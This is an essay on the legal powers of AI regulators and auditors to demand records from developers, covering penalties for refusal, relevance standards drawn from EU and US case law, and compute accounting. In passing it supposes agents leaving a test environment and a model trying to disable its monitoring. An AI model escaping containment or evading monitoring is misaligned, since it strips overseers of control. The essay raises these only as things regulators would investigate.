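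The same principle very probably applies when the Commission questions an AI developer it may later fine. The Commission could ask how many agents left a test environment, when they left and which models they ran on, and it could demand the logs. It could also ask how many operations a training run used, even if the answer put the model over a legal threshold. The developer could refuse a request to list every model it had unlawfully failed to notify, but it would still have to answer the other questions.

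After a safety incident, the most useful question is often why the safeguards failed, but an honest answer may come close to admitting that the company neglected its duty to reduce risks. This problem rarely arises in price-fixing cases. The Commission can obtain any internal review the company has already written. If there is none, a law could require the company to explain the failure but bar the regulator from using the explanation as evidence for a fine. The regulator could still use the logs to prove its case. This seems a good trade-off when the main aim is to prevent another incident, though it would be too generous if the ban also covered evidence the regulator found independently.

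### How a law could answer these objections

Letting a company seek review before any penalty deals with most honest disputes. The company would file a specific objection before the deadline, hand over everything it did not dispute, and get a decision from a judge or independent tribunal. If it lost, it would get a short new deadline and be in violation only after missing it. The decision has to come much faster than it did in the British platforms' challenge to Ofcom.

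Any wait would do less harm if the developer deposited the disputed records with the court, which would keep them sealed and unopened until it ruled. The developer could then no longer gain by delaying until the records had disappeared. Model weights are too valuable to move, so the developer could instead preserve them on its own machines and give the court a digital fingerprint, a short code that would reveal any later change to the files.

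Once a tribunal has upheld the request, daily penalties work better than a single fine, because the company cannot pay once and keep its secret. They also remove the need to guess how serious the hidden breach is. The amount still has to suit the company. At $1 million a day, a developer would need 300 days to reach the $300 million in the first example. EU competition law allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day, which would reach €300 million in 110 days.

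Regulators can punish refusal without proof of harm and still meet the AI Act's requirement of intention or negligence. That requirement offers little protection to a company that misread the law, since EU courts have not accepted mistaken legal advice as an excuse for breaking competition rules. Fault is hard to prove, however, because the company also holds the evidence of it. A sensible rule would make the company explain why it could not answer and require the regulator to disprove the explanation.

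Regulators could also draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing records would have supported their suspicion. Punishing a company on this basis is risky, because it may have refused for reasons unrelated to guilt. Using the inference to decide which rules apply is much easier to justify. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 operations for a model and will not show its chip logs. The law could presume that the model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 until the developer proves otherwise. The developer would have to follow the extra safety rules but would not be fined for an unproven breach. However, regulators cannot discover an unknown danger by inference, so adverse inferences should supplement the duty to answer.

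Suspending a model puts the most pressure on a developer, but it also hurts customers who did nothing wrong. The FRONTIER Act is more cautious than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which has an automatic ban. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model only after finding, at least preliminarily, an imminent catastrophic risk. A preliminary order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing. Refusing to answer would not be enough for a suspension, which could leave the secretary unable to act against a developer that withheld evidence of the risk.

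A narrower power would fill this gap. Once a tribunal had upheld its request for information, the regulator could delay a new release if it needed the missing information to judge whether the model was dangerous. Products already on the market would stay available unless other evidence showed a serious risk. But delaying a release puts no pressure on a developer that wants the model only for its own researchers. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover development and internal use, and a suspension for refusing to disclose would need to cover them too.

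### Refusing a private auditor

Unlike a regulator, a private auditor does not answer to voters, may have commercial reasons to ask for more than it needs, and may also work for the developer's competitors. If refusing its demand were enough to trigger a fine, a private firm would in effect be exercising a public power. British company law allows something close to this for financial auditors, but they have long-established standards that AI auditors lack.

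A two-step procedure would be safer. If the developer refused an auditor's demand, the auditor would report the disputed item to the regulator, which could reject the demand or adopt it as its own. Only refusing an adopted demand would be a violation, and the developer could contest that demand like any other from the regulator. Meanwhile, the auditor would record the refusal in its report and limit its conclusions accordingly. The regulator would need a short deadline, perhaps two weeks, or the annual audit would end before it decided.

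The FRONTIER Act is more direct. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor, who could see unredacted records "at any time". Developers that violate this part of the bill would face penalties of up to $1 million a day, presumably including for shutting the auditor out. Only the federal attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek the penalty, so a public official would still look at the dispute before it reached a court.

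The US House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also give auditors a reason to insist on access. An auditor could lose its licence if a model it verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. It could defend itself by showing that it identified the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out, but this would be hard to show if it had accepted a refusal without objecting.

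Developers need protection from careless auditors in return. Brundage and colleagues propose written agreements that specify what auditors may examine, how they may store and use it, and when the developer may restrict or revoke access. Auditors who broke confidentiality would face contractual, professional and, where appropriate, legal sanctions. A law against refusal could build on this by treating an auditor's serious breach of the security rules as a lawful excuse. The excuse should last only until the auditor fixes the breach or a replacement takes over. Otherwise, a developer could use a single breach, such as a lost laptop, to end the audit.

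## How relevance should be defined

A company commits a refusal violation only if the request was valid, and many disputes about validity will be about relevance. The legal definition of relevance therefore largely determines how useful an information right is. A narrow definition lets a developer leave out almost anything it would rather keep private, while a very broad one lets a regulator go through a company's files without knowing what it is looking for, or just to punish a company it dislikes.

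The developer applies the definition first, because nobody else knows what records exist. This caused trouble for the European Commission in a competition investigation of Facebook, now Meta. In March 2019, the Commission asked for internal documents by category. *T-451/20* (Alessi, 2026), a presentation on the court case that followed, reports that the company submitted only a handful, although the Commission had expected many more to be relevant. The company may have acted in good faith, since people can honestly disagree about whether a document belongs to a category.

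### Four tests

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the documentation that providers must already keep and any other information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with the Act. The Commission decides what is necessary when it writes the request. If it fines a provider for not answering, the EU's Court of Justice can review that decision. Article 91 does not assign a burden of proof, but competition cases suggest that the Commission must explain its purpose clearly and that the company must then show which items go beyond it.

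It is less certain whether a provider can go to court before it is fined. In competition law, a company can challenge a binding decision that orders it to supply information, and the decision must mention this right. The European Commission's text of Article 91 does not mention court review, so judges would first have to decide whether a request under that article is binding enough to challenge.

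When the scientific panel asks for information, that information must instead be "necessary and proportionate" for the panel's own tasks, which include warning the AI Office about systemic risks. Information about a danger that no rule yet covers might meet this standard even if it did not help anyone assess compliance. The European Commission's implementing rules use another phrase for access to a model, "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

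American agencies generally work under a looser test, from the Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices and later demanded reports on how they were complying. The companies called this a fishing expedition because the agency had not accused them of any new violation. The Court rejected that objection and held that an agency may investigate even if it only wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must be "not too indefinite" and the information must be "reasonably relevant".

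The agency judges relevance first, and lower courts have generally accepted its judgement unless it was obviously wrong. A company that considers a subpoena unreasonable has to prove it. But the agency normally needs a court order before it can punish the company for resisting.

In Illinois, the auditor's right covers "all materials reasonably necessary to comply with the third party's obligations". The word "reasonably" should entitle the auditor to records that a competent auditor would want, even if the audit could barely be completed without them. Since the Act names nobody to settle disagreements, in practice the developer decides what is reasonably necessary. A court would consider the question only if the Attorney General sued, and the Attorney General would then bear the burden of proof.

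A fixed list removes most of these arguments because the legislature decides what is relevant. The regulator only has to show that an item is on the list, and a court only has to interpret the wording. But a list can omit relevant items. The Illinois General Assembly required the state's emergency management agency to create a reporting mechanism that records, among other things, whether an incident was connected with a developer's internal use of a model. It left that item off the list of facts a developer must disclose, so a developer could argue that it may leave that answer blank.

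### The cement questionnaire

In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), decided alongside the Buzzi Unicem case, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained how precisely the Commission must state its purpose.

The Commission had sent HeidelbergCement a 94-page questionnaire with 11 sets of questions. It asked for details of a large number of transactions involving 12 member states over ten years. The company had 12 weeks to answer ten of the sets, and the Commission refused to give it 18 more weeks. The Commission explained the purpose of the questionnaire in two short paragraphs that mentioned import restrictions, market-sharing, price coordination and "other anti-competitive practices" in cement and related products.

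A lower court criticised this explanation as very general but accepted it. The Court of Justice rejected it, holding that the Commission must state its purpose precisely enough for judges to compare the information with that purpose. The Commission doesn't have to reveal all its evidence or give a detailed legal analysis, but it must make clear what it suspects. In this case, the company could not tell exactly which products the Commission was investigating. The Court annulled the Commission's decision, as Kluwer Competition Law Blog reports.

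The timing of the request also mattered. Lexgo's *Court of Justice annulled Commission's requests for information in cement cartel case* notes that the Commission already knew enough to describe its suspicions more precisely, having inspected cement companies' premises and sent HeidelbergCement three earlier requests. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could send a fairly general request in the week after an incident but would have to be more specific months later.

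The ruling had little effect on the investigation. According to White & Case's *Highest EU court strikes down vague and ambiguous information requests*, the Commission had already closed the case in July 2015 without a decision against any of the companies.

If the Commission told an AI provider only that it was "assessing compliance with the AI Act", its request would be too vague, because almost any record could bear on some duty in the Act. A request "to check whether the training of this model exceeded 10^25 operations" would be precise enough. It is less clear whether the Commission must also suspect an infringement. In competition cases it has to identify the infringement it suspects, but Article 91 of the AI Act refers only to assessing compliance, which a regulator can do as a routine check. A precise question may therefore be enough, though a provider could still argue that the stricter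 competition rule applies.

### Search terms and staff messages

After Meta's disappointing reply, the Commission stopped relying on categories. In November 2019 it ordered the company to hand over documents that certain employees had written or received in a given period and that contained certain search terms. Meta no longer decided what was relevant, but the searches could return documents that had nothing to do with the case.

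The two sides negotiated the terms for months. In May 2020 the Commission issued new orders with different terms and cut the number of employees from 58 to three. Meta sued in July anyway. In August, while a judge was considering whether to suspend the orders, Meta submitted almost a million documents. The company compared the Commission to a fishing super trawler, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU court rejects Meta challenge against EU antitrust requests for information*.

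The EU's General Court, which is one level below the Court of Justice, dismissed the case in May 2023. It was the court's first ruling on a request based on search terms, according to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Under the test the court applied, as Alessi explains it, information is closely enough connected with an investigation if the Commission could reasonably suppose, at the time of the request, that it might help to determine whether the infringement took place. The Commission did not have to justify each search term. In practice, "necessary" is therefore much closer to the American "reasonably relevant" standard than it sounds.

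The General Court reviewed only the search terms that Meta had specifically challenged. It reasoned that even if it struck out a vague term, Meta would still have to produce the documents that the other terms identified. Meta appealed partly because the court had refused to assess the request as a whole, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-496/23 P* (2024). The objection has some force, since a hundred search terms could each be defensible but together produce far more documents than an investigation needs. Britain's High Court left a similar question open when it upheld Ofcom's demands.

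Meta also complained that the searches would pick up private material. Documents unrelated to its business that contained sensitive personal information went into a virtual data room, where the Commission could examine them and decide which it needed. Meta could ask for irrelevant documents back. But the data room did not cover business documents that contained personal information, and Meta appealed on that point too.

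The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026) summarises the advice the Court received in February 2026. Advocate General Athanasios Rantos thought the Commission did not have to show that each document was relevant, and that judges should not assess necessity by the number of documents alone. He also accepted the treatment of business documents containing personal information, because the ones Meta cited contained nothing sensitive. His opinion does not bind the judges, who had just begun deliberating, so the Court may not uphold the General Court's test.

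An AI regulator could limit its searches as narrowly as the Commission did. To find out what OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face breach, it might search for terms such as "message board" and "internet access" in the late May to mid-July messages of the few people who handled the alerts. Searching two years of everyone's messages for the word "dangerous" would be nearly useless at a company where people routinely discuss dangerous models, and it would expose many private conversations.

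A regulator can usually start with the logs. Messages become relevant if the remaining question is what people understood or why they did nothing.

### One request under four tests

Suppose that in December 2028, after the Illinois audits have begun, a developer that operates in Illinois and the EU receives a request for its monthly compute since January, split between training, reinforcement learning, internal use and safety research. The request is fairly mild, because none of the 44 figures reveals how a model works.

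Each test in the table has a different assumed purpose. The Commission wants to know which models exceed 10^25 operations. The FTC is checking whether the developer kept its public promise to devote 20% of its compute to safety research. The Illinois auditor is checking compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks. The fixed list contains only the training compute of each model.

| Compute used for | "Necessary" (AI Act) | "Reasonably relevant" (*Morton Salt*) | "Reasonably necessary" (Illinois) | Fixed list |
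|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, but for each model | Yes, as part of the total | Yes | Yes, but for each model |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, but for each model | Yes, as part of the total | Yes | Only if the list counts it as training |
| Internal use | Not for this purpose | Yes, as part of the total | Yes | No |
| Safety research | Not for this purpose | Yes | Only if the framework makes a commitment about it | No |

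Company-wide monthly totals would be poor evidence for the Commission. At 1.44 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. A developer that reported 40 million chip-hours of training in March could have trained five models at 10^25 operations each, or none. The Commission would need figures for each model, and the developer could fairly argue that company-wide totals were not necessary for the stated purpose. The totals would be much more useful if the Commission were looking for undeclared models.

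The FTC could obtain the most information, even though its investigation concerns only safety research, because nobody can check a percentage without the total. It would first have to read the promise carefully, because OpenAI promised a fixed amount. In 2023 the company promised to devote 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to research on controlling superintelligent AI, spread over four years. As it acquired more chips, the share of its compute going to this research each month could fall well below 20% even if it kept its promise.

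In Illinois, the figures for training and reinforcement learning help the auditor look for models that the framework should cover. Internal use is relevant because a large developer must describe in its framework how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". The Act does not define "extensively", but a sharp rise in internal compute would be good evidence that such use had begun. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks of internal use. If it sends none, the auditor can use the monthly figures to judge whether it should have made an assessment.

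The Act does not require a developer to spend any particular share of its compute on safety research. If a developer promises 10% in its framework, the auditor has to check the promise, because the developer must comply with its own framework. If the developer makes no such promise, the share it spends is hard to call reasonably necessary for the audit. A developer could therefore narrow the audit by promising less. The figure could also be relevant under the AI Act, since the EU's code of practice calls on its signatories to provide appropriate resources, including computing power, for managing systemic risk. The Commission could use it to help check whether a signatory had done so.

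All four tests also depend on how the developer sorts its work. Suppose that in one month it uses 40 million chip-hours for training, 15 million for reinforcement learning, 12 million for internal use and 3 million for safety research. Safety research makes up 4.3% of the total. If 5 million of the reinforcement learning chip-hours went into teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, the developer might count them as safety research and report 11.4%. The request also leaves out chip-hours used by customers. If customers used another 80 million, the original 3 million would be 2% of all chip-hours.

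A regulator should define the categories in its request so that each chip-hour is counted once, and should include a line marked "other". The regulator may not care how much compute customers use, but it needs that figure to reconcile the total with the data centre's logs.

### Unreleased models and abandoned runs

Developers will often argue that records of an unreleased model are irrelevant because nobody outside the company can use it. This argument has some support in the EU, where it is disputed whether the Act applies to models in testing. It is weaker in Illinois, where a model trained with more than 10^26 operations counts as a frontier model whether or not it is released, and the developer's safety framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights. An auditor can hardly check that security without knowing which unreleased models exist.

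Abandoned training runs are harder to classify. The Illinois definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model, so a company might be covered even if it never finished one. But a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A model abandoned after 4 × 10^25 operations falls short, so the rules on frameworks would not apply to it on its own.

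The abandoned run could still count toward the threshold later. If the developer resumed training the abandoned model and used another 7 × 10^25 operations, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. An auditor who saw only the second run would wrongly conclude that the finished model was below the threshold.

The reason a developer abandoned a run may matter more than the compute the run used. Developers stop runs because of software faults, disappointing results or a shortage of chips, and few records of those runs would interest a safety regulator. If a developer stopped a run because the model had tried to disable its monitoring, the records of that run would be among the most important in the company. The regulator can't tell these cases apart until it knows why the developer stopped the run.

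A law could require a short entry for every abandoned run above, say, a tenth of the legal threshold. The entry would state the run's dates, how much compute it used, why the developer stopped it and whether the developer kept the weights. The regulator could then ask for the full records of the few runs that seemed important. A developer could give a false reason, but that would be a false statement to the regulator, which an employee or a later investigator might expose.

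### Records held by cloud providers

A relevant record is of little use if the law doesn't cover the company that holds it. Article 91 allows the Commission to send requests to the provider of the AI model, but does not mention the cloud company that rented chips to the provider. The Illinois Act entitles the auditor to materials without stating who must supply them, and its penalties apply to developers. American agencies can generally subpoena third parties, and Ofcom can send notices to a website's suppliers.

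Even without such a power, a law could define a developer's records as those it holds or has a right to obtain. This would normally include its usage data from a cloud provider, which it can ask for. A developer might avoid disclosing that data by signing a contract that gave it no right to obtain it, so the law should also require developers to keep access to their usage data for a fixed number of years.

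The cloud provider's records would answer only some of the questions in the worked request. They can show how many chips the developer rented and for how long, but often not whether it used them for training or safety research, so they are most useful for checking the total. A request sent to the cloud provider should cover only the developer's accounts, because other customers' logs would rarely be relevant.

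### Drafting options

Legislators can combine these tests. Article 91 already does so by pairing a list of the documentation that providers must keep with a residual clause for other necessary information. The list allows quick answers to routine questions, and the residual clause covers what legislators did not foresee. The drawback is uncertainty about everything outside the list. Developers may also argue that the residual clause covers only items similar to those on the list, so the law should say expressly that the clause goes further.

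A presumption of relevance would strengthen the list. The regulator could demand a listed item without explaining why it mattered, and the developer would have to supply it or prove that it could not help with the stated purpose. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows its own records. The presumption suits compute figures and incident logs, which developers should be keeping anyway. However, regulators will collect some figures they never use, and a developer with an unusual business may have to spend time proving that clearly irrelevant items are irrelevant. In the United States, the developer would still need a chance to object before any penalty.

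Any list of relevant information will go out of date. One written in 2023 might not have separated reinforcement learning from the rest of training, because developers then used comparatively little compute for it. Periodic updates would help, and an agency can usually make them faster than a legislature. But letting an agency update the list gives the legislature less control and developers less stability. The agency might also add items after every scandal and never remove any. To limit this, each item could expire after three years unless the agency explained what it had learnt from it. New items should normally apply only to future records, since a developer can't report a monthly breakdown of compute that it never measured.

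The best arrangement probably uses a different standard for each kind of record. Monthly compute by purpose, the compute for each large run and incident logs could be on a list of records presumed relevant. For other records, the regulator would have to state a specific question and explain how the information could reasonably help answer it. It could demand staff messages or model weights only if less sensitive records were not enough to answer the question. Private auditors could use the same list but would need the regulator's support to obtain anything else.

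Reviewing logs before messages would sometimes slow an investigation. Messages may be the only good evidence of what staff knew before an accident, and a company could delete them while the regulator worked through the logs. The regulator should therefore be able to immediately order the company to preserve its messages, before anyone has decided whether the regulator may read them.
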